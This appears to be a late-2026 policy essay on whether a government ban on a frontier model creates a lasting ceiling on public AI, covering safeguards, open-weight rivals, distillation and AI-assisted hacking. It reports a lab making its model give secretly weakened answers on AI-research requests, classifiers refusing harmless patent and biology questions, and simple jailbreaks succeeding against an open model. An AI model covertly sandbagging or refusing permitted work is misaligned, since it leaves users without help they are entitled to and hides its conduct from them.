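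OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI, too, had been moving some of its checks to earlier stages. In August, it described stronger monitoring and security for its research after the Hugging Face break-in in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days before Mills's report, covers sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

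In the replies that Mills prints, neither company disputed that its internal models were much stronger than its public ones, and neither promised to stop training or to keep future models internal. Some of her sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The replies don't settle whether they would, because both companies left themselves free to decide case by case.

The employees who would stop training have the more consistent position if the danger is loss of control, because a model that is never trained can't deceive anyone. But a lab that stops alone leaves the frontier to its competitors, a problem that Schneier raised about bans and that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out in July. By then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that urges Washington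 to back an international framework able to slow development. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Other proposals fall between a halt and business as usual. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, and Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) would require a lab to offer the new model to the public during that period.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

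Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much danger people should accept for better tools. But Palmer's conclusion and the replies to it also depend on five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **Must later releases match the banned model?** The answer depends on whether a lab can remove or block the one ability that officials object to and still sell a model that is better at everything else.

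2. **Can a government bind the rivals?** Schneier's delay needs at least one capable developer outside the rule. It also matters whether rivals could keep up without public frontier models to learn from.

3. **Does progress below the ceiling matter?** Better harnesses and lower prices could give people much of what they wanted from a stronger model. They would matter less to someone whose work requires an ability that no permitted model has, however well equipped.

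4. **Do internal models affect people who can't use them?** If a private model changes which posts people read, how safe their software is or whether they find work, then the race still matters to them. If its effects stay mostly inside the lab, Palmer's conclusion is closer to the truth.

5. **Does a ceiling slow the labs?** Without new public models a lab might earn less and have less to spend on the next generation. It could also move computing power from customers to research and hide its progress from competitors. In the first case the internal-public gap might stay modest, while in the second a ceiling would widen it from both sides.

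## Later releases: whether a new public model must match the banned one

Palmer expected every later flagship to be at least as strong as Fable 5, and therefore to stay off the market. By December the flagships were stronger, but anyone could buy them, partly because the Commerce Department had lifted its June order and partly because a lab can sell a model without offering everything it can do.

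### Four ways to release a strong model

A lab can train a weaker model for the public, pass some requests to an older model, block a field such as hacking, or sell only to customers it trusts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did all of these, sometimes with the same model. Whether any of them would satisfy a ceiling depends on what the government measures. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so Fable is just as dangerous if officials look at what the weights can do, but a good deal safer if they look at what a customer can get out of the product. Lutnick's order treated the two models alike. When Fable returned with the same weights and one more classifier, the Department was in effect judging the product rather than the weights.

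Selling a smaller model is the simplest way to stay under a ceiling. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra, the middle of the three GPT-5.6 models, as roughly level with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines results on office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. On the version it introduced in September, the flagship Sol scored 47, Terra 42 and the smallest model, Luna, 38. A smaller model is somewhat worse at everything, and probably falls furthest behind on long jobs, since Anthropic found that Fable's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. But a lab has less reason to block harmless questions to a model that is too weak to do much damage. The lab can also distill the small model from a flagship it never sells.

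Fallback makes no difference to the customer on most requests, but a large difference on some. Fable's app notifies the customer when Opus 4.8 answers instead. On the API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the programmer had turned on the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In Anthropic's hacking tests, with the fallback off, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress.

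The classifiers also flag many harmless questions. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer sure that a narrow filter for bioweapons was enough. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe found that Fable would not answer innocuous patent questions if the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and that it seemed even more restrictive after its return in July. When Artificial Analysis ran its index on Fable in June, about 8% of the tasks triggered the fallback, mostly science questions.

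Most people who trigger the classifiers are probably harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose that one session in a thousand is an attempt at misuse and that the classifiers catch every attempt. If the classifiers trigger in 5% of sessions, the upper end of Anthropic's early estimate, then 49 of every 50 triggers affect someone who meant no harm. The one in a thousand is a guess, but with ten times as many attackers, four in five triggers would still affect harmless users. Fable's customers also gave up some privacy, because Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers, to look for new jailbreaks.

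A lab can also block a kind of work without offering a substitute. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, will review code for security problems and patch them. But OpenAI made it refuse more advanced tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates how an attacker could use a flaw). Defenders also write these to check that a flaw is real, so they can't use Astra for part of their ordinary work. They may be better off with an older model for that step. In Anthropic's tests, even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit that had alarmed officials in June.

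Anthropic at first didn't tell users when it was limiting Fable's help with frontier AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes the policy, which appeared deep in the 319-page system card. When Fable detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the secrecy was a problem for many more people, because a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable was unable to help or the limit had been applied. After a day of protests, the company apologized and said it would make the limit visible.

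Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier AI research while stopping its customers from doing the same. He expected the imbalance of power to grow, and a visible notice doesn't address that complaint. AI research may be the one field where a small restriction matters to people who never ask about the subject. The restriction slows outsiders who might otherwise build a competing model, which leaves everyone else with fewer models to choose from.

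Trusted access restricts people outside the approved list more than those on it. Approved security firms get Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists Fable without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its hacking safeguards still in place. A student or small company with the same legitimate need gets the restricted product, or nothing if the lab has released no public version. Getting onto a list can also be impossible. The Steptoe columnist noted that nobody had published the list of about 20 organizations with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that there was no way to apply.

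### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's role in access

Sol was the first major flagship to appear after the order, and at first its release seemed to support Palmer. On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The government's request for a limited release came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June, but it objected to this kind of process as a "long-term default" and said that it planned a general release within weeks.

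The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. On 8 July, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) had given that date. On 10 July, Tarre's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (2026) described Sol, Terra and Luna as generally available in ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the API.

A ceiling on general ability set at Fable 5's level would have narrowly allowed Sol, which Artificial Analysis scored at 59 on 17 July, compared with 60 for Fable 5. In hacking, Sol was closer to the models that worried officials. OpenAI reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't put together a complete one by itself. The government's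 interest in Sol makes more sense as a concern about hacking than as an attempt to enforce a general limit.

About a week after the general release, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now choosing which organizations got Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models early. The companies had until then made that choice themselves, through Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. One source said the White House would use Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, to decide which companies could have new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

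Both accounts could be largely true, because the government can pick who gets a model early and still let the company decide when everyone else gets it. Altman had been talking about a preview and CNBC's sources about early partners, and none of them described officials refusing a general release. The word "entirely" is harder to believe. The Commerce Department had forced Fable offline five weeks earlier, and a company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to turn down a request. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, had objected that no law or process governed the choice of customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes her as saying it was "just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out".

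If there was an unspoken ceiling at Fable's level, it didn't stop the next release. Six weeks after the order, the public could buy a model about as good as the one the government had taken away. By 24 July Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5, from its cheaper line, which scored 61 on the index, one point above Fable 5. The margin is small, but Opus 5 kept it on two later versions of the index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* called it the most capable model available. Artificial Analysis put its cost at $2.03 per test task, against $2.75 for Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* adds that it came without the data retention that Fable's customers had to accept.

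### Astra and the updated Fable

The next delay was OpenAI's own decision. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was slowing the release of Astra and pausing some other work on models. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. If both labs had faced the same ceiling, their plans should have been more alike. A federal review process existed by then, but it was voluntary and the government hadn't published the details.

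On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would release the model broadly anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. The company also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity and slow, pause or stop people's work. Astra went on sale on 3 September, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* records. The delay lasted about a month at most. OpenAI responded to the danger it had found by limiting which requests the public model would answer.

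Palmer's argument doesn't cover this outcome. He reasoned about a car that is either legal or illegal, but Astra is more like a car that anyone can drive at full speed except on certain roads. OpenAI did plan to loosen some restrictions within weeks by giving approved defenders in Daybreak a less restrictive version that could confirm flaws and analyze malware, but the public's access would stay the same.

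Anthropic loosened its safeguards on the same day that OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra. Anthropic said the updated Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also offered a way to monitor business customers for misuse without storing their data. These are the company's own figures, and it was preparing for a stock market listing and facing customer complaints about refusals. But outside measurements suggest the safeguards were at least tolerable for general work. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the fallback produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 8% recorded in June, which was a share of tasks.

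Fable 5.1 also changed the fallback, sending some flagged requests to Opus 5, which matched the banned model on general tests, and others to Opus 4.8. Two months earlier, in July, Romero had presumed that later models would keep falling back to the level of Opus 4.8.

### The public models of December against Fable 5

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 60 in June and Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November, but the scores come from different versions of its index, so they don't show that the best public model gained five points. The 60 is from version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 16 June, while Fable was offline. On launch day a week earlier, Fable 5 had scored 64.9 on an older version. Comparing that score with November's would suggest that Anthropic had made no progress.

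Artificial Analysis keeps changing its index because models get too good at the old tests. Version 5, launched on 27 October, dropped three tests, added two and made several others harder. The company's page on Fable 5 now marks the model as outdated and shows no score on the current index. A fair comparison therefore has to use models that the company tested on both the older and newer versions of the index.

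| When | Fable 5 | Later public models, scored at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| July | 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Opus 5 61 |
| 1 September | 62 | GPT-5.6 Sol 61, Opus 5 63, Fable 5.1 66 |
| Later in September (version 4.3) | 50 | GPT-5.6 Sol 47, Opus 5 51, Fable 5.1 53, GPT-6 Astra 53 |
| November (version 5) | no score | Fable 5.1 50, GPT-6 Astra 57, Opus 5.5 59, Gemini 4 Carbon 60, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Fable 5.2 65 |

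Scores can be compared only within a row. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by three or four points in September. On version 5, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model 50, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives its successor 65. If Fable 5 is also a little weaker than Fable 5.1 on the new tests, Fable 5.2 is more than 15 points ahead of Fable 5, the model the government banned.

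The same reasoning applies to the other two companies, with somewhat less certainty. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5 in September, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained another five in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, was ten points ahead of Fable 5.1. But changes to the tests can shift models relative to each other. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on version 4.3 and were seven points apart on version 5. The exact margins over Fable 5 are therefore uncertain, but only a very large shift would put the banned model back ahead of any of the three.

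These scores are also a fairly good measure of what customers get. Artificial Analysis tests Fable with the fallback on, so its score includes the questions that the safeguards send to a weaker model. Fable 5 still scored four points above Opus 4.8 in June. This result doesn't fit Romero's suspicion that the safeguards had lowered the effective public frontier to Opus 4.8, although the test came before the stricter July classifier he complained about.

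*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models also top a second index, the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. When Hong tested them on real tasks from Epoch's own work, neither met the standard the group expects of an employee. The strongest public models still have a lot of room to improve, so users would lose more from a ceiling imposed now than from one imposed when models could already do everything people want. The strongest models are also expensive to run. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per test task, more than any of the 72 other models in the comparison.

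The Intelligence Index has no separate score for hacking, the ability that led to the order. A model could gain 15 points on the index without giving the public any more help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI both designed their safeguards to have roughly that effect. The figures show there is no ceiling on general ability, but what the companies block is better evidence of whether there is one on hacking.

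### Failed, moved, or never a ceiling

The government withdrew the order, and Fable 5 itself was back on sale before any stronger model came out, so labs didn't need to get around the ceiling. Saying that the ceiling failed would wrongly suggest that they did so while it was still in force. There is also no good evidence that officials set a level and later raised it. Lutnick never named a level, and officials restricted Sol, which was slightly weaker than Fable overall, after taking Fable offline.

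A condition on safeguards explains more of what happened. Fable returned once Anthropic had added a classifier and made promises about future models. OpenAI rated Astra's most dangerous abilities critical, yet the model still went on sale, with those abilities closed to the public. The condition delayed Fable by 19 days and Sol by 13, but neither delay kept the public a whole generation behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have each since released at least one more generation, and the larger of Anthropic's two jumps was from Fable 5.1 to 5.2.

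Hacking is the exception, because something like a ceiling has outlasted the order there. Companies enforce it through classifiers, refusals and lists of approved customers. They have loosened it a little; Anthropic, for example, cut interventions by 60% for some users. But the public can't buy the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 or Astra, and the restrictions will probably cover more of ordinary programming as models improve, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack it. Palmer's argument is therefore strongest for independent security researchers without an approved employer, whom he didn't have in mind.

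Five months of releases are limited evidence, for two reasons. The labs choose which models to offer, so the record leaves out any model that a lab held back because it expected trouble. The government also kept the right to reimpose its controls. Officials may have a limit in mind that no public model has reached yet. If so, the order against Fable did not set the real limit, which is still to come.

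### What would prove Palmer right

A future ban would have to last much longer than the one in June to overlap with the next release. Anthropic released a new Fable in June, September and November, so a ban of three weeks, or even two months, can end before the next version is ready. At that pace, a six-month ban would cover about two launches. If the government then refused those successors too because they were at least as strong as the first model, it would be following the rule Palmer described.

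A true ceiling would also require officials to reject the version with safeguards, whatever classifiers, fallbacks or lists of blocked subjects it used. If they allowed a model to do everything except hacking, the public would be in the same position as with Astra. The government might refuse openly, or it might set an impossible condition, such as requiring a model that nobody can jailbreak. The second kind of refusal would be harder to recognize, because it would still seem possible for the lab to win approval.

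The refusal would also have to cover equally strong models from other companies. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to GPT-5.5 and lose only five points. If OpenAI had been free to release Sol that week, those customers would have lost only one. The lab would also have to keep using the refused model and training stronger ones, since otherwise there would be no stronger private model for the public to envy.

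None of this requires a formal order. Officials could ask for a few more weeks at the end of each preview, and the labs could keep agreeing, while everyone called the arrangement voluntary and temporary. Scores on a single version of an index would be a better guide than the official descriptions. On version 5, the best public score rose from 58 on 27 October to 65 by late November. If that score stayed flat through two or three rounds of new flagships while the labs reported internal-model results that no customer could reproduce, that would answer Palmer's question, even if nobody had announced a limit.

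## Rival companies and open-weight models

The June order applied only to Anthropic. If it had lasted, the company's customers could have switched within a month to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost as good as Fable 5, and in September to the stronger GPT-6 Astra. A ceiling on a single American lab would therefore hold the public back for a few months at most. A ceiling on every American lab would hold the public back longer, because the strongest developers outside it are Chinese companies, which trail the Americans and often publish their models' weights. Estimates of their lag range from six weeks to ten months.

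### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual measurement looks backward. A researcher takes a new open-weight model, finds the first closed model that scored as high, and counts the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when C = D. Epoch estimates C, D and a together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

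In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average is more reliable than any single comparison. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, but its confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3 includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, so the gap had not been closing on this measure.

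Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a different scale meant for comparisons over time. He counted from the day a model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in summer 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was level with Fable 5.1, then 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched the original Fable 5 after 175 days.

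Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, saw a clearer trend. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months for the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1, and 4.8 or 6 months for the current agents, depending on which closed model counts as the first. But the trend rests on only three eras, and the analysts chose the models and tests for each themselves.

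### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the US frontier depend heavily on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. The first index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suited Kimi K3. Epoch's also includes hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

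Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days may make it look better than it is, for the same reason. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which has harder tests, Fable 5.1 scores 50. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and Ergo at about 38. So Moonshot has caught up with Fable 5.1 on one index but not on another from the same company.

Whether the questions are secret matters even more. Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on published questions or very similar tasks, and a company trying to prove it has caught up has a strong reason to do so. Part of the difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured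 host can lower a model's score. Some closed labs have also had access to supposedly private tests. But practical experience also suggests that test scores can understate how far behind open models are. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on the tests they chose.

The lag also varies by ability. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Open models were about 7 months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a slightly shorter hacking lag for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as closed models released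 four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with the four-month gap for hacking but not with Epoch's four-month gap overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a June model, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's seven-month average gap for Chinese models covers every year since 2023, including a time when the gap reached 14 months.

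For someone who wants help with a letter or a short program, the four-month estimate is probably about right. The private tests are a better guide for long or unfamiliar jobs, where the models differ most and have not been trained on the questions.

All these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. Anyone planning a ceiling needs a forecast of how long rivals will take to match today's best model. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended the trends of the two fastest Chinese labs and estimated that each would match Mythos Preview between eight and nine months after its April announcement. That is nearly twice the lag already measured for Kimi K3 on the same index, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. If Mythos Preview was about as strong as Fable 5, as the same article estimated, then Raschka's figures suggest that Moonshot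 matched it in just under seven months, slightly earlier than forecast. On Epoch's index, Moonshot may not have matched it yet.

### When a ceiling stops limiting users

Suppose the government sets a ceiling at month 0, just below the strongest American model, which we call generation 0. American labs finish a new generation every three months, about as often as Anthropic released new versions of Fable in 2026. Rivals not bound by the ceiling match each generation d months after the American labs finish it and sell it to anyone, so they release generation n at month 3n + d. The table shows the best model available inside the American labs and the best available to the public.

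| Month | Newest American internal model | Public, if rivals are 4 months behind | Public, if rivals are 7 months behind | Public, if rivals are 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | generation 0 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 3 | generation 1 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 6 | generation 2 | generation 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 9 | generation 3 | generation 1 | generation 0 | below 0 |
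| 12 | generation 4 | generation 2 | generation 1 | generation 0 |
| 15 | generation 5 | generation 3 | generation 2 | generation 1 |

If rivals are a year behind, the ceiling lasts long enough for the American labs to finish four more generations while the public gets nothing better, and a customer would see exactly what Palmer described. The public misses only one generation if rivals are four months behind, and then starts getting better models again.

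After that, users stay behind the American labs, by two, three or four generations in month 15, but the models they use improve as fast as everyone else's.

The ceiling hurts American labs most after month d. Until then, it stops them from selling models that no competitor can offer either. Afterwards, they may sell only models below generation 0 while a foreign company sells generation 0, then 1, then 2. Their customers can switch to that company, but the labs are still bound by American rules. Officials would then have a good reason to raise the ceiling. If officials used the first of Hoefer's two tests, and controlled only models that add to what an adversary can already get, American labs could sell whatever their rivals sold, and the ceiling would become a delay of d months for everybody.

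Actual dates match the shorter columns, at least on the measure most favorable to open models. If the government had kept all American models at or above Fable 5's level off the market from 12 June, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, by 4 November, 145 days later. Ergo would not have helped, because the rule would have covered Amazon as an American company. If the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests is more accurate, the ceiling would have kept limiting people until at least February.

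The comparison is flawed, however, because Moonshot's engineers could query Fable 5 for months before they published Kimi K3.1 Pro. A real ceiling would have prevented that access.

### Whether rivals could keep up with hidden models

Schneier estimates that open models are less than a year behind. The best reason to doubt this is that people measured the lags while American labs were selling their best models, and the lags may grow once rivals can no longer distill those models.

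Chinese labs want that access. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that a company that has to match the frontier wants to learn from the newest model.

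How much the rivals gain is harder to establish. Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 to find out what a distiller could get from it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A model trained on Opus's full written reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. A distiller therefore loses 8.6 points on this test when a lab shows only summaries. This gap doesn't measure the full value of distillation, since both models learned from Claude.

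Chinese labs also have much less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Yet *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that since the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese labs had been improving their Intelligence Index scores faster than the American ones. Distillation could explain this, but the article lists other possible reasons: repeating what another lab has done is easier than doing it first, labs can train for the tests that everyone watches, and the comparison covered only the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. The article concluded that distillation had contributed something, but that nobody outside the labs knows how much. *America First* similarly said that Kimi K3's makers were "definitely borrowing something from US models", but that Chinese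 labs had also invented techniques that American labs now use.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore wanted to know what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They separated what Chinese labs do with their own computing, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The second group includes distillation but also smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees, purchased training environments, and the use of American models as research tools. A public ceiling would cut off distillation of models above the ceiling, and help from them, but would leave most of the rest alone. Rivals could also go on distilling everything below it.

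Mythos Preview is the closest thing so far to a test of secrecy, since the public never got that model and Fable blocks most help with hacking. Zhipu nevertheless released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that it, too, could build complete attacks on software by itself. So keeping the first model with this ability from the public gave defenders about four months. Distillation may still matter, because Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Zhipu had distilled hacking skill from leading American models. But the release of GLM-5.3 suggests that a rival can match a hidden model's abilities without querying it, perhaps by learning from weaker models and doing the remaining work itself.

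Suppose secrecy does halve the rivals' speed. They start seven months behind and need six months for each new generation, while the American labs still need three. They match generation 0 at month 7, generation 1 at month 13 and generation 2 at month 19. By then the American labs are on generation 6, and the public has fallen from two generations behind to four. But the rivals still passed the ceiling at month 7. If secrecy had slowed them from the first day, they would still have passed it, only later, because anyone who keeps improving eventually passes a fixed level. Secrecy widens the gap between internal and public models, which supports Palmer's worry about models kept inside the labs but not his claim that nothing stronger than the banned model would reach ordinary people.

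Published estimates of the lag already understate that gap, because they compare models that the public can use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that some of Moonshot's apparent progress in July came from American labs holding back stronger models while the law was unclear.

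Better evidence on distillation may come soon. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new defenses had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation explains most of the catching up, and other American labs defend their models as well, Chinese models trained from now on should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too early to test this, since Moonshot had announced it by the end of October.

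### Attacks with open models

A ceiling on American models is supposed to keep dangerous hacking skill away from criminals, but open-weight models are quickly undoing that. With GLM-5.2 in June, security firms were already telling Axios that attackers could run a capable model without relying on a commercial provider (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu was more careful with the next model, holding the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security firms. But when Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways around the released model's safeguards, they succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude, a comparison that benefits Anthropic because it sells a competing product.

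Epoch AI, which doesn't sell an AI model, tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Mozilla publishes the code for these fixes before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 succeeded on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including preparation. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about the same in total but failed.

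CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that by late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had noticed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

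The British warning partly supports both sides. A ceiling on closed models would have reduced what the resellers could offer, but it would not have affected the open models. To make the ceiling work against attackers, a government would have to extend it to every supplier.

### What a ceiling on every supplier would need

Such a government would have to begin with open weights, and the compromise that brought Fable back would not work for them. Fable's classifiers work because every request passes through Anthropic's servers. AISI points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Officials could therefore judge a closed model with its safeguards in place, but they would have to judge an open one by everything its weights can do, and bar the publication of some models outright. Washington has not tried to do this, and the White House's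 voluntary framework reportedly leaves open models out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The government could presumably stop Amazon from publishing the next Ergo, but it couldn't stop Moonshot or Zhipu, so a universal ceiling needs China's agreement. Compliance would be easy to check, because officials on both sides could test whatever the other side's companies released, without inspecting any laboratory. But if one company published a single model above the limit, it would permanently end the ceiling at that level for the whole world.

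China may not want the bargain, either. In the timeline above, its companies gain customers from an American ceiling as soon as they pass it. A shared fear of AI-assisted attacks could outweigh that, and Beijing has begun to draft some of the rules it would need. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one stated aim. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance,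 as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

These draft rules would not create a ceiling, because Americans could still use Kimi in a browser and the controls would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro's published weights. But the rules would let Beijing slow or refuse the release of later weights. If Beijing decided that its best models were too valuable to give away, it could make an American ceiling last longer even without an agreement.

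Nobody can recall the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the lowest ceiling a government could now impose on everyone is the level of the best of those models. The best on the Progress Index is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranks above the model that the government banned in June. A new ceiling could stop people from getting better models, but it could not return public AI to its level in the spring of 2026.

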